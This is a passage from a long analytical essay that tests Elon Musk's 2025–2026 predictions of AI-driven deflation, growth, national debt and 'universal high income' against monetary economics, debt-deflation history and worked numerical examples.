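The weakest premise is that the money supply can't grow as fast as output. Creating money takes only a computer entry, while even robots need metal, energy and time to produce goods. To hold inflation at its 2 percent target while output grew by 20 percent, the Fed would need the money supply to grow by 22.4 percent. M2 grew by about 27 percent in the year to February 2021, when the Fed bought bonds on a huge scale and the Treasury sent out checks.

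A productivity boom would also leave the Fed unusually well placed to prevent deflation. Central banks usually fight falling prices by cutting interest rates, but they can't cut far below zero, because people can hold cash instead of accepting a negative return. Rugaber reports that Jefferson argued in November that if AI permanently speeds up productivity growth, firms will want to borrow and invest more, which will push interest rates up. If firms were willing to pay 10 percent a year after inflation to finance robots, and inflation were 2 percent, interest rates would be around 12 percent and the Fed would have plenty of room to cut them. The outcome that Kamath suggested, in which AI takes rates to zero, would be more likely if investment collapsed.

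The Fed's debate about AI in 2026 has been over whether it risks easing too early. Warsh used to say that AI would let the economy grow without worsening inflation, which might allow lower rates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agreed. In *AI Is No Excuse for the Fed to Cut Interest Rates* (2026), Bill Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, doubted that most of the rate-setting committee would agree. In May Alberto Musalem, who runs the St. Louis Fed, called it "risky to rely on the prospect of higher productivity growth" to bring down inflation, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Musalem says it’s risky to bet that AI will ease inflation* (2026). The committee raised rates in September, and as of early December investors expected another increase at its next meeting.

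Neither side of that argument gives much support to Musk's prediction of deflation. If the skeptics are right, inflation is the problem. If the optimists are right, the Fed will cut rates because it expects AI to hold prices down, and the cuts will increase borrowing, money and spending. A central bank would also try to prevent deflation if it fully believed Musk's prediction.

The Fed might fail, or act too late. Officials learn about a change in productivity growth from statistics that come out months later and are then revised. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said in May that "understanding structural economic change as it happens" is one of the most fundamental challenges policymakers face (Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*). The Fed also can't mail money to households. It can buy bonds and make borrowing cheaper, but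 if nobody wants to borrow, it needs Congress and the Treasury to spend.

Japan is the best evidence for this reply. The Bank of Japan cut its main interest rate almost to zero in 1999 and began buying bonds in large amounts in 2001, but consumer prices still fell slightly in most years until 2012. In 2013 the bank adopted a 2 percent inflation target and bought far more bonds, yet inflation stayed below the target for most of the next decade. Most of the new money stayed in banks' accounts at the central bank, because companies were paying off debts and were reluctant to borrow more.

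Japan's experience shows that a determined central bank can miss its target for many years. But Japanese prices typically fell by less than 1 percent a year, not 12.5 percent, and they fell in a stagnant economy where few firms saw anything worth investing in. Musk predicts the opposite conditions. Japan's example makes mild deflation believable after a failed AI boom, but gives little support for steep deflation during a successful one.

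A central bank could also let prices fall. The economist George Selgin argued in *Less Than Zero* (1997) that it should do so when productivity rises, because cheaper goods pass the gains on to everyone even if wages don't rise. The Fed would have to give up its 2 percent inflation target to follow this advice, and it has shown no sign of wanting to.

### Deflation from plenty and deflation from collapse

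Selgin's argument applies only to deflation that comes from rising output. The United States had something like it between 1870 and 1896, when consumer prices fell by about a third, or between 1 and 2 percent a year, while output grew by roughly 4 percent a year. Railroads, steel mills and new farmland increased the supply of goods faster than the money supply, which was tied to gold, could grow. Wages fell less than prices, so most workers could buy more.

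Falling prices hurt people in debt. A farmer who had borrowed $1,000 when wheat was expensive had to sell more bushels every year to make the same payments. Anger over this was a major issue in American politics until the election of 1896, when the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan on a promise to expand the money supply with silver. The country as a whole grew richer over the period, despite two severe depressions.

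Between 1929 and 1933, prices and output in the United States each fell by about a quarter, and unemployment reached roughly 25 percent. Thousands of banks failed, the money supply shrank by about a third, and frightened people held on to their money. Total spending in dollars dropped by almost half. Factories could have made as much as before, but they didn't have enough customers.

A price index alone can't distinguish the two. Compare Musk's scenario with a slump that lowers prices by exactly the same amount:

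| | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Money | +5% | −5% |
| Velocity | unchanged | −12.5% |
| Output | +20% | −5% |
| Prices | −12.5% | −12.5% |
| Total income in dollars | +5% | −17% |

The last row matters most to anyone in debt, because people repay debts in dollars. Suppose a household has a $250,000 mortgage and a $100,000 income that changes in line with the total. In the boom it earns $105,000, so the mortgage is slightly easier to repay, even though $250,000 now buys more goods. In the slump it earns about $83,000, so the mortgage rises from 2.5 years' income to 3.

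### How debt makes deflation worse

In *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933), the American economist Irving Fisher explained how deflation can turn into a spiral. He argued that falling prices do the most damage when people already owe too much.

The spiral starts when borrowers or their lenders get scared and many people try to pay off debts at the same time. To raise the cash, they sell houses, shares and unsold goods for whatever they can get, which lowers their prices. Paying off bank loans also destroys money. With less money in the economy and people spending it more slowly, the general price level falls.

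Businesses with debt then get into trouble, because their interest payments don't fall with prices. For example, a furniture maker with $1 million in sales, $800,000 in wages and materials, and $100,000 in interest on its loans makes a profit of $100,000. If all prices and wages fall by 12.5 percent, its sales drop to $875,000 and its costs to $700,000, but it still owes $100,000 in interest. Its profit falls by a quarter, to $75,000. If it can't cut wages or get cheaper materials, it loses $25,000.

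Some firms go bankrupt, and others cut production and lay people off. The newly unemployed spend less. Those who still have jobs worry and hold on to more cash, which lowers velocity again. Prices fall further, so every remaining debt is worth more in goods. Bankruptcies also weaken the banks, which lend less. By this stage, real interest rates can be high even when nominal rates are low. If prices are falling by 10 percent a year, a loan at 2 percent has a real interest rate of about 13 percent.

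Each person is acting sensibly, but together they make the problem worse. Fisher estimated that by March 1933 Americans had reduced their debts by about 20 percent in dollars. But the purchasing power of a dollar had risen by about 75 percent, so the real burden of their debts had grown by about 40 percent (0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40).

Fisher believed governments could always stop the spiral by raising prices back to where they were when people had borrowed. Prices began to recover in 1933, after President Franklin Roosevelt took the United States off the gold standard.

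### If wages disappear before payments begin

Musk predicts deflation from an abundance of goods and services, but his timetable could produce deflation from falling demand. He expects AI to take office jobs first, says the transition will be rough, and describes government as "very slow moving", with AI developing perhaps ten times faster. If he is right, many people will lose their wages before any universal high income exists.

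The effect on total spending depends on where the saved wages go. Suppose an insurance company replaces ten clerks, who together earned $600,000 a year, with software that costs $100,000 a year. The company saves $500,000 a year. It could cut its prices by that amount, leaving its customers with more to spend elsewhere. It could also build something, or pay the money to shareholders who spend it. In all these cases the money becomes somebody else's income, and total spending holds up even though the clerks are worse off. But if the shareholders leave the money in the bank, total spending falls, because the clerks would have spent most of their pay.

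So far in the AI boom, companies have invested so heavily that the Fed worries about too much spending. While this investment continues, a collapse in demand is unlikely, even if some workers lose their jobs. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) reports that in November Warsh described such a case, in which growth stays above its long-run average but automation raises unemployment. He presented it as an illustration, not a forecast.

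Warsh also said the boom could end if years of heavy investment did not produce the expected returns. Share prices would then fall and the economy would slow. If AI had already displaced many workers by then, companies would stop building data centers while those workers still had no wages, so neither group would be spending.

Household debt could then turn a slump into Fisher's spiral. A clerk who has lost her job may be able to pay the mortgage from savings for a few months, but after that she sells the house or the bank takes it. Hundreds of such sales in the same suburb lower the value of every house there, including those of neighbors who still have jobs. Banks that have lost money on mortgages lend less to everybody.

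The result might well be a mixture, with AI lowering the cost of some goods while lost wages reduced demand for all of them. Both would lower prices, and an enthusiast could easily mistake the second effect for abundance. One could check whether total income in dollars was still growing, which would mean prices were falling because goods had become plentiful, or shrinking, which would mean people were running out of money to spend.

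Payments to households would be most useful in the second case. In a slump, shops and factories have goods they can't sell and workers they can't afford to keep. Giving money to people who have lost their wages would bring back customers, even if the economy produced no more than it did before the slump. The payments would have to arrive before the foreclosures, and they would need to replace lost wages rather than make everyone rich.

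## February 2026: what Musk told Dwarkesh Patel about jobs, growth and debt

On February 5, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a conversation of nearly three hours with Musk, co-hosted by John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe. In the transcript, which Patel (2026) published as *Elon Musk - "In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space"*, Musk talks about companies without staff, very fast growth and the national debt. Nobody in it mentions mass unemployment, universal high income or deflation, although people often cite the interview for Musk's forecasts of all three.

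### How deflation entered the coverage

Fortune covered the interview two days later in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’* (Ma, 2026). The article quoted Musk's remarks to Patel about the debt, then noted that Musk had said much the same on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in November, when he also warned of deflation. A careful reader could tell which quotes came from which interview.

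The Belgrade weekly Vreme published a version that follows Ma's article closely and credits the Croatian site Index.hr. This version leaves out the sentence about Kamath, so the deflation warning comes straight after the February quotations and seems to belong with them. The English text also gives the American debt as $38.5 billion instead of $38.5 trillion, probably because the Serbian word *bilion* means a trillion.

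The phrase "explosive unemployment" has also been attached to the interview, but it is not in the transcript, and Musk is not known to have used it elsewhere. Its origin is harder to trace. Vreme uses "explosive" only for the growth of the public debt. Oninvest quotes Musk predicting "explosive growth in the global economy" at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. Someone may have merged one of these uses of the word with his forecasts about jobs.

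### Companies without people

Musk told Patel and Collison that companies made up only of AI and robots will "vastly outperform any corporations that have people in the loop", and that this will happen very quickly.

Musk gave the example of people whose job title was "computer." He described skyscrapers with 20 or 30 floors of them doing calculations that a laptop with a spreadsheet can now do. He asked his hosts to imagine a spreadsheet in which people still calculated some of the cells, and said it would be much worse than one calculated entirely by machine.

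This is because a chain of steps can go no faster than its slowest step. Suppose a spreadsheet has 1,000 cells, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a computer takes a millionth of a second per cell. The whole sheet takes a thousandth of a second. If a clerk takes over one cell and needs ten seconds for it, the sheet takes ten seconds, 10,000 times as long, and a faster computer won't help. A company has the same problem if software does the work but a manager approves each order.

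This is a good argument about any step that a machine can do as well as a person, but it doesn't show that every step in a company is like that. Some customers pay for a human being, as people do at concerts. Others need somebody to hold responsible, and Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human. But a company could keep a few people for these purposes and dismiss nearly everyone else, so these exceptions protect few jobs.

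Musk again expected office work to change first. He said he would be surprised if "digital human emulation", meaning AI that can do anything a person can do with a computer, was not solved by the end of 2026. He thought customer service, which he estimated was worth close to $1 trillion a year, would be an easy early market. An AI could use the same apps as the call centers that companies already hire, so those companies would not have to rebuild their systems.

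In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this sequence. He argues that an AI that could do anything a person does at a computer could also operate a robot by remote control, as if playing a video game, so physical work should follow almost at once. This is right about the software, but somebody still has to build the robots, and Musk considers the hand harder to engineer than the rest of the robot. Mowshowitz also doubts Musk's dates in general: "If Elon Musk gives you a timeline on something, it means nothing."

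Patel asked how much of the human work at a Tesla plant the next Optimus could do, and Musk guessed 10 to 20 percent, maybe more. He said Tesla would still increase its headcount, because output would grow faster than output per worker. For example, if 100 workers make 100 cars, and robots double each worker's output while sales triple, the company needs 150 workers.

Both predictions can be true for a while. Musk called making human companies more productive "simply a short-term thing", so Tesla could hire for some years before companies without staff overtook it. But if Tesla triples its sales in a market that grows more slowly, its rivals will lay people off, so one company's headcount is a poor guide to employment as a whole.

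For much of the interview, Musk worried about having too few workers. He wants the United States to refine more of its own metal ore but said it can't do this with people because "you just run out of humans". China has four times the population, and he believes its people work harder. In this part of his argument, robots would fill the labor shortage before they put anyone out of work.

### Robots that build robots

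Musk called Optimus an "infinite money glitch", a term for programming errors that let video game players collect unlimited money. He repeated his argument that gains in software, chips and dexterity multiply one another, and added that the robots can then build more robots.

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 robots and each can build one more per year. The company has 2,000 robots after one year, 4,000 after two and 8,000 after three. If the robots also become twice as productive every year, each builds one in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. The company then has 2,000, 6,000 and 30,000. Because this growth speeds up, Musk's claim that self-building robots could transform the economy does not depend on wild assumptions about any single robot.

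It does depend on parts. Suppose suppliers can make only enough motors for 5,000 robots a year. The company still reaches 6,000 robots in the second year, but then 11,000, 16,000 and 21,000 in the next three. However clever the robots become, the stock grows by only 5,000 a year, and the growth rate falls from 200 percent to 31 percent within three years.

Patel said this forecast implied "double digit" economic growth within years, and Musk replied, "Yes. I think that's right." An economy growing 10 percent a year doubles in a little over seven years, compared with 35 years at the recent American rate of 2 percent.

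### Land and copper

Collison objected that labor is only one of the things an economy needs. He asked whether land prices also mattered, and said Optimus was "not quite an infinite money glitch" if copper or some other input ran short.

Musk dropped the word "infinite" but said the economy could still grow by "many, many orders of magnitude", perhaps a millionfold. He estimated that capturing a millionth of the sun's energy would mean an economy roughly 100,000 times the size of today's.

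This doesn't answer Collison's question about land and copper, because plentiful sunlight doesn't make up for a shortage of either. Musk also assumed that output rises in proportion to energy use, but Americans use about as much energy as they did in 2000 and produce over 60 percent more. And a very distant limit on the economy's size doesn't show how fast the economy will grow. At 10 percent a year, an economy needs about 120 years to grow 100,000-fold.

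A shortage of copper, for example, could matter soon. The world makes about 90 million cars, trucks and buses a year. If robots made ten times as many, all electric and each with about 80 kilograms of copper, they would use 72 million tonnes of copper a year, about three times the 23 million tonnes or so that mines now produce for all uses.

Long before carmakers used all that copper, its price would rise. Manufacturers would switch to aluminum wiring where they could. Mining companies would dig poorer ores that are unprofitable today, and robots would make the digging cheaper. How far growth can go therefore depends on how easily producers can replace whatever is scarce.

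Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means that producers need inputs in fixed proportions, like one steering wheel per car. The higher the number, the more easily one input can stand in for another. Suppose natural inputs such as land and minerals earn 10 percent of all income today, and machines and workers earn the rest. Call the quantity of machines and workers R and the quantity of natural inputs N, and set both equal to 1 today. With an elasticity of one-half, output is

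Y = 1 / (0.9/R + 0.1/N)

With an elasticity of 1, it is R to the power 0.9 times N to the power 0.1. If robots increase R while N stays fixed, the two formulas give very different futures:

| Increase in machines and labor | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 7.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | about 500 times |
| 1 million times | 10 times | about 250,000 times |

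The lower elasticity caps output at ten times today's level, however many robots there are, while the higher one makes Musk's enormous numbers possible. Nobody knows which is more accurate over several decades. The lower figure is the better guide to forecasts of the next few years, because factories and power lines last a long time, which usually makes substitution harder in the short run.

Research on AI and growth has reached similar conclusions about bottlenecks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that the limit on growth may be "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo modeled an economy in which computers can do all the work essential to growth, so human labor is no longer a bottleneck and output grows as fast as computing power. The model supports Musk's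 belief that the shortage of workers could end, but it does not establish how fast companies can build chips and power stations.

Musk himself supplied much of the evidence that companies can't build power plants, chip factories and robots very fast. He told his hosts that gas turbine makers were sold out through 2030 because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. A new chip factory takes about five years to reach high-volume production. He expected chips to be piling up by the end of 2026 because companies would lack the electricity to run them. He also warned that production of the Optimus robot would rise slowly at first, since almost every part is new and has no existing suppliers.

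Musk's solution is for robots to build the missing factories and refineries. Patel pointed out that this is circular, because making a million robots takes the manufacturing capacity the robots are supposed to provide. Musk answered that a small number could get the process going "pretty quickly". That may be true eventually, but today's factories and suppliers have to produce the first robots. Musk's own account of those suppliers makes double-digit growth more believable for the late 2030s than for the late 2020s.

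Scarce natural inputs would also affect who gains. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, finds that this scarcity could worsen the fall in wages from automation. When machines are plentiful but land is scarce, an extra worker adds little to output, and people bid up the price of land. Rents could then rise while manufactured goods became cheaper. A family that had lost a wage would pay less for appliances but might still be unable to afford its apartment.

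### "1000% going to go bankrupt"

Patel then asked what the point of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had been if the economy was about to grow so fast. Musk had spent part of 2025 running DOGE, which tried to cut federal spending.

Musk said that waste and fraud are bad in themselves and that he had also wanted to delay national bankruptcy. Interest on the national debt already cost more than the military, at over $1 trillion a year. Without AI and robots, he said, "we are 1000% going to go bankrupt as a country", and DOGE might have postponed this until they arrived.

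Musk has said for more than a year that only AI and robots can fix the US debt. In September 2025 he told the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, that the country was "toast" if they didn't. He repeated this to Kamath in November and to Patel in February. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that "we're not gonna solve it by trying to save our way there" (Stan, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt*). By then he had concluded that almost nobody in the White House, Congress or the courts wanted to cut spending.

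Musk gave the latest version of this argument in an interview with the podcaster Tim Pool, released on December 6. He said that "the only solution to not going bankrupt is superintelligence robots" and that only they could prevent "total societal collapse" in the United States and other countries (Welch (2026), in *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'*).

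### Why the United States need not default

Unlike a company, the American government owes money that its own central bank can create. If investors refused to lend to the Treasury, the Federal Reserve could buy government bonds with new dollars. The law prevents it from buying them directly from the Treasury, but banks and bond dealers would keep buying new bonds if they knew they could sell them to the Fed. Ma gives this as one reason an outright default is unlikely.

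Musk made the same point a few minutes after his bankruptcy warning, while explaining why Washington tolerates fraud. He said states have to stay roughly within their budgets or go bankrupt, but "the federal government just prints more money".

Greece had no such option in 2012 because it owed euros, which its government couldn't create. Its private creditors had to accept large losses. Japan owes more than twice its annual output, but it owes yen and has kept paying. A government can still choose to default on debt in its own currency, as Russia did on its ruble bonds in 1998. Congress could also force a default by refusing to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing.

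The real limit is inflation. If the Fed created trillions of dollars to pay the government's bills while output grew slowly, prices would rise, and bondholders would be repaid in dollars that bought less. People on fixed pensions could also buy less, just as if the government had taxed them to cover the debt. Ma cites a warning from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, that "some form of crisis is almost inevitable" unless policy changes. This version of Musk's worry is serious, and it doesn't depend on the Treasury running out of dollars.

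### Whether only AI and robots could help

The debt was $39.5 trillion in July, according to Fortune (2026). Economists usually compare it with a year's national output (GDP), because a larger economy can support a larger debt. It is about 124 percent of GDP, including money the government owes to its own trust funds, such as Social Security's. The debt owed to everyone else is about 100 percent of GDP.

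Three things move this debt ratio. Interest adds to the debt. So does the primary deficit, which is the gap between the government's spending and its revenue before it pays any interest. Growth in GDP, measured in current dollars, lowers the ratio by increasing the number at the bottom of the fraction:

New ratio = old ratio × (1 + interest rate) / [(1 + real growth) × (1 + inflation)] + primary deficit as a share of GDP

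This calculation assumes that the government pays 3.3 percent interest on average and runs a primary deficit of 3 percent of GDP, which is close to the current position. If real output grows by 2 percent and prices rise by 2 percent, the ratio of debt to GDP rises from 124 to about 126 percent in a year. It would keep rising after that, so Musk is right that the debt burden will grow on the present course.

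He is wrong that "nothing else" could change it. Reducing the deficit by about 2.1 percent of GDP, or nearly $700 billion a year, would hold the debt at 124 percent of GDP. That would be painful, and DOGE fell far short of it, but higher taxes and lower spending together could do it. The United States has also reduced a debt of this size relative to GDP before. Debt held by the public fell from about 106 percent of GDP in 1946 to about 23 percent in 1974, after decades of growth, some inflation and budgets that were often close to balance.

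Musk told Patel that the Government Accountability Office had put federal fraud at about half a trillion dollars a year, near the top of its published range of $233 billion to $521 billion. Patel objected that an official report had found only about $70 billion in Social Security over seven years. Recovering the full $521 billion would save 1.6 percent of GDP, but with that saving alone, the debt-to-GDP ratio would still rise slowly.

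Musk's claim is more convincing as a prediction about politics. Voters dislike higher taxes and lower benefits, and faster growth would spare politicians from choosing between them. With 2 percent inflation, real growth of about 3.8 percent a year would stop the debt-to-GDP ratio from rising. AI might plausibly raise growth that much without robots that build robots, although nearly doubling a rich country's growth rate would be a remarkable change.

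### What deflation would do to the debt

Suppose Musk gets the growth he expects. If GDP is $100 and the debt is $124, interest at 3.3 percent raises the debt to about $128.

If real output grows by 10 percent and prices rise by 2 percent, GDP rises from $100 to $112.20. The primary deficit, at 3 percent of GDP, adds $3.37 to the debt, which ends the year at about $131.50. The ratio of debt to GDP falls to 117 percent. If these conditions continued, it would fall to about 95 percent after five years and 76 percent after ten, without any cut in the deficit.

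But Musk also predicts falling prices. If output grows by the same 10 percent and prices fall by 8 percent, GDP rises only to $101.20. The debt is almost the same as before, at about $131.10, but the ratio of debt to GDP rises to 130 percent. After five such years it would be about 153 percent, even though the economy would be producing 61 percent more goods and services.

This is because the government owes a fixed number of dollars and collects its taxes in dollars. A factory that makes 10 percent more cars and sells each for 8 percent less takes in only about 1 percent more, and the tax on its sales and profits can't grow much faster than that for long.

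| Real growth | Change in prices | Growth of GDP in dollars | Debt ratio after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +2% | 4.0% | 126% |
| 10% | +2% | 12.2% | 117% |
| 10% | unchanged | 10.0% | 119% |
| 10% | −4.5% | 5.0% | 125% |
| 10% | −8% | 1.2% | 130% |

In this example, 10 percent growth would still reduce the ratio as long as prices fell by less than about 3.8 percent a year.

The row with a 4.5 percent fall in prices is the most awkward for Musk, because it follows from his own theory of deflation. If money grows by 5 percent a year and velocity stays the same, GDP in dollars also grows by 5 percent, however much the robots produce. If they raise output by 10 percent, prices fall by 4.5 percent, and if they raise it by 50 percent, prices fall by 30 percent. In both cases the debt ratio ends the year at about 125 percent. On Musk's assumptions, extra production would not reduce the debt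 ratio unless it also changed interest rates or the deficit.

Kamath had suggested in November that deflation might bring interest rates to zero. That would help, but an 8 percent fall in prices would raise the ratio to between 125 and 126 percent even if the government paid no interest. Interest payments would also take years to reach zero, because the Treasury pays the old rate on each bond until it matures.

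A boom is more likely to raise interest rates. About a third of the debt that investors hold comes due within a year. If the Treasury had to refinance a third of everything it owes at 12 percent, its average rate would rise to 6.2 percent. With 10 percent growth and 2 percent inflation, the ratio would then fall only to about 120. If the Treasury paid 12 percent on all its debt, the ratio would rise to 127.

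The deficit wouldn't stay at 3 percent either. In a boom with stable prices, tax revenue would probably grow faster than spending, and the government might soon run a surplus before interest. Deflation would make a surplus harder to reach, because Social Security raises pensions when prices rise but doesn't cut them when prices fall. The government would owe retirees the same number of dollars while its revenue barely grew. Their checks would buy more, but the Treasury would have to borrow to pay them.

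Ma also pointed out that deflation would increase the real burden of the debt. Musk's predictions of a solved debt crisis and significant deflation are compatible only if the deflation is mild or the deficit shrinks a great deal.

The Fed could remove the conflict by creating enough money to stop prices from falling, but Musk's forecast of deflation assumes that it can't.

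## April 2026: federal checks without inflation

Musk's forecast of deflation assumed that the government could not create money as fast as robots created goods, but he still proposed that it hand out money. Shortly after midnight Eastern time on Friday, April 17, 2026, he wrote on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". He added that "there will not be inflation", since output would grow far more than the money supply. He pinned the post, according to Fox Business. Some reports date it to April 16, probably because it was still Thursday farther west.

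The same day, an X account called DogeDesigner posted a 59-second video in which Musk says "We're basically just issuing money to people" but still predicts deflation. The video had more than 600,000 views within hours. QOSHE's *Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income And Deflation*, a copy of an International Business Times article, gives the source only as "what appears to be a recent interview". Musk's words match his conversation with Peter Diamandis at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, which the financial news site Longport dates to March 11.

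Diamandis released the conversation as a podcast on March 17 and posted another excerpt on June 11. *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’* (Rogelberg, 2026) treated that excerpt as part of a "recent conversation". Musk's predictions that robots will run out of things to do for people and that money will lose its relevance therefore also date from March. In the full transcript from Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, Musk introduces his remarks about issuing money by putting the chance of a great future at about 80 percent, "maybe more".

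### From a warning to a way of paying

Musk explained the April proposal in a follow-up post, writing that creating money normally just raises the price of what the economy already makes, without giving people more goods. But if AI and robots massively increase output, he wrote, "you actually MUST issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation". The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* interprets "disinflation" as deflation.

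The equation of exchange implies that prices stay level if money and output grow at the same rate and velocity doesn't change. If output grows by 20 percent and money by only 5, the state could create enough money to make up the difference and give it away. In November Musk had said governments would be unable to close this gap, but in April he treated it as a source of income for everyone.

The checks do not produce goods, so they can only change who gets the goods. Suppose an economy consists of a landlord with $90,000 and a cashier with $10,000, who each spend all their money once a year. Output then rises by 20 percent. If nobody creates money, prices fall by a sixth and both can buy 20 percent more. If the government instead creates $20,000 and splits it equally, prices stay the same. The landlord then has $100,000 and can buy 11 percent more, while the cashier has $20,000 and can buy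 twice as much.

The landlord has paid for part of the cashier's check, not through a tax bill but by giving up the lower prices he would otherwise have had. As the economist Peter C. Earle writes in The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics*, new money "redistributes claims on output". He means this as a criticism, but for someone who has lost their wages it is the best argument for the plan. Falling prices help people in proportion to the dollars they have, so they don't help an unemployed person with no savings.

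Jang, in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, prefers falling prices. She wants the central bank to keep total spending growing at a steady rate and let prices drop as productivity rises. Debts would stay affordable because dollar incomes would still rise. This works well if most people keep their wages. If income shifts from workers to the owners of machines, millions of households can have nothing to spend even when total spending stays on target.

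In the March clip, Musk expects deflation as well as checks. Both can happen only if the checks increase the money supply by less than output grows. If output grows by 20 percent and the money supply by 10 percent, prices fall by about 8 percent. Larger checks mean less deflation, and above a certain size they cause inflation.

### What the gap would pay for

The Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures* puts M2 at $23.4 trillion in September 2026. If output grew by 20 percent in a year and velocity stayed the same, the money supply could also grow by 20 percent, or about $4.7 trillion, without raising prices. That is $17,300 for each of roughly 270 million American adults. Growth of 10 percent would allow about $8,700 each.

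Musk forecasts that the economy will grow tenfold in ten years, or about 26 percent a year, which would allow a check of $22,500 per adult. Output actually rose at an annual rate of only 2.2 percent in the second quarter and 3.4 percent in the third, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026). At 3.4 percent a year, the check would be about $2,900.

Economists call the profit from creating money seigniorage. Governments have always had some. Accepting 2 percent inflation, as the Fed does, would add about $2,100 to the check in the 20 percent case. But even the $22,500 is closer to a basic income than a high one.

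If a high income means $60,000 a year for each adult, roughly what a typical full-time worker earns, providing it would cost $16.2 trillion, about half of everything the country produces. Creating all of that money would increase M2 by 69 percent in a year. Even with output up by 20 percent, prices would rise by 41 percent. To keep prices level, the government would have to raise about $11.5 trillion of the $16.2 trillion, roughly twice what it now collects in taxes, by taxing, borrowing or owning part of the economy.

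Musk's proposal could provide a high income by today's standards if such growth lasted several years. If output and money both grew by 20 percent every year, the check would too, reaching about $62,000 in the eighth year, still without inflation.

The check would still be a small part of a much larger economy. The money a government can safely create in a year, as a share of output, is the growth rate divided by velocity. Macrotrends' *M2 Money Velocity (1959-2026)* gives velocity as 1.41, so growth of 20 percent allows payments worth 14 percent of output. The share would be the same in the eighth year as in the first. By the eighth year, output would be about $440,000 per adult, and someone living on a $62,000 check would be poor compared with anyone who owned robots.

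The payments also depend on how fast the economy is growing, not how rich it has become. Suppose growth falls to 2 percent after eight years at 20 percent. The country is more than four times as rich as it was at the start, but it needs only 2 percent more money, so the safe payment drops from $62,000 to about $7,500 in one year. A government that had promised people enough to live on would have to tax, borrow, or let prices rise.

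Widerquist, who supports a high basic income, objects to the plan partly for this reason. He thinks the country can't rely on growth to cover the payments year after year, and expects it would eventually have to tax wealthier people so that they spend less when recipients spend more.

### Bank lending and velocity

These figures assume that the government creates all of the new money, but banks and the Fed already create some. M2 grew by $1.26 trillion, or 5.7 percent, in the year to September 2026 without any universal checks. If this growth continued, the government could add only the difference between it and the total growth possible without inflation.

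| Output | Velocity | Money growth without checks | Room for checks | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | unchanged | none | $4.7 trillion | $17,300 |
| +20% | unchanged | +5.7% | $3.3 trillion | $12,400 |
| +20% | unchanged | +15% | $1.2 trillion | $4,300 |
| +20% | +5% | +5.7% | $2.0 trillion | $7,400 |
| +20% | −5% | +5.7% | $4.8 trillion | $17,900 |
| +10% | unchanged | +5.7% | $1.0 trillion | $3,700 |
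| +3.4% | unchanged | +5.7% | none | $0 |

The last row is close to the economy of late 2026, in which money is growing faster than output and prices are rising.

In a robot boom, the third row is more likely than the second. Companies would want to borrow heavily to build factories, and their bank loans would leave less room for checks. The Fed could discourage lending by raising interest rates, but then companies would build fewer robots and output would grow more slowly.

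A more radical answer is to stop banks from creating money. Irving Fisher, who developed his theory of debt and deflation during the Depression, proposed this in *100% Money* (1935). Banks would have to hold a dollar of government-issued money for every dollar in a checking account, and could lend only money that savers had agreed not to withdraw for a time. The government would then collect nearly all the profit from creating money. Musk has not proposed anything like this, but without it, new money from banks would fill part of the gap that his plan would fill with federal checks.

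Velocity is harder to plan for because the checks could change it. If the government moves spending power to people who spend quickly, velocity may rise. A 5 percent increase would cut the safe payment from $12,400 to $7,400. If frightened people save their checks, velocity falls and the government can send more without causing inflation, but only until people start spending, as Americans did after the pandemic. If the government doubled the checks because inflation was low in the first year, inflation might rise in the third.

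### Treasury money without debt

Ellen Brown, an author who campaigns for public banking, gives the fullest defense of Musk's plan on the website ScheerPost. She argues that the Treasury should create the money instead of selling bonds. She points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to coin money and regulate its value, and that Abraham Lincoln's government issued paper "greenbacks" during the Civil War.

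Brown accepts that the American colonies tended to cause inflation by printing too much paper money. She argues that AI creates the opposite danger of too little money for too many goods, because machines don't buy food or clothes. She concludes that universal high income is "essential to prevent deflation". This is a good argument if the robots' owners neither spend nor invest the money they make from them, but in 2026 AI companies are investing heavily.

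Brown also believes that present debts can never be repaid because banks create the money they lend but not the interest they charge. This is mistaken, since the same dollar can pay more than one debt. A baker who borrows $100 and owes $105 can earn the extra $5 by selling bread to the banker, who pays for it with interest the baker has already paid.

Her case for debt-free money does not depend on that mistake, but the saving would be smaller than it sounds. When people deposited their checks, their banks' reserves at the Fed would grow by $4.7 trillion, from about $3 trillion now. The Fed pays banks interest on reserves to keep market interest rates where it wants them. At 4 percent, interest on the reserves from the first year's checks would cost it $187 billion a year, and each new round of checks would add to that. The Fed could require banks to hold the reserves without interest, but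 this would amount to a tax on banks and their depositors.

The greenbacks are a poor precedent for payments without inflation. They helped the Union win the war, but consumer prices in the North rose by more than 70 percent during it. By Brown's own reasoning, prices rose because the government was printing money much faster than a wartime economy could produce goods for civilians.

### Why rents could rise while robots get cheaper

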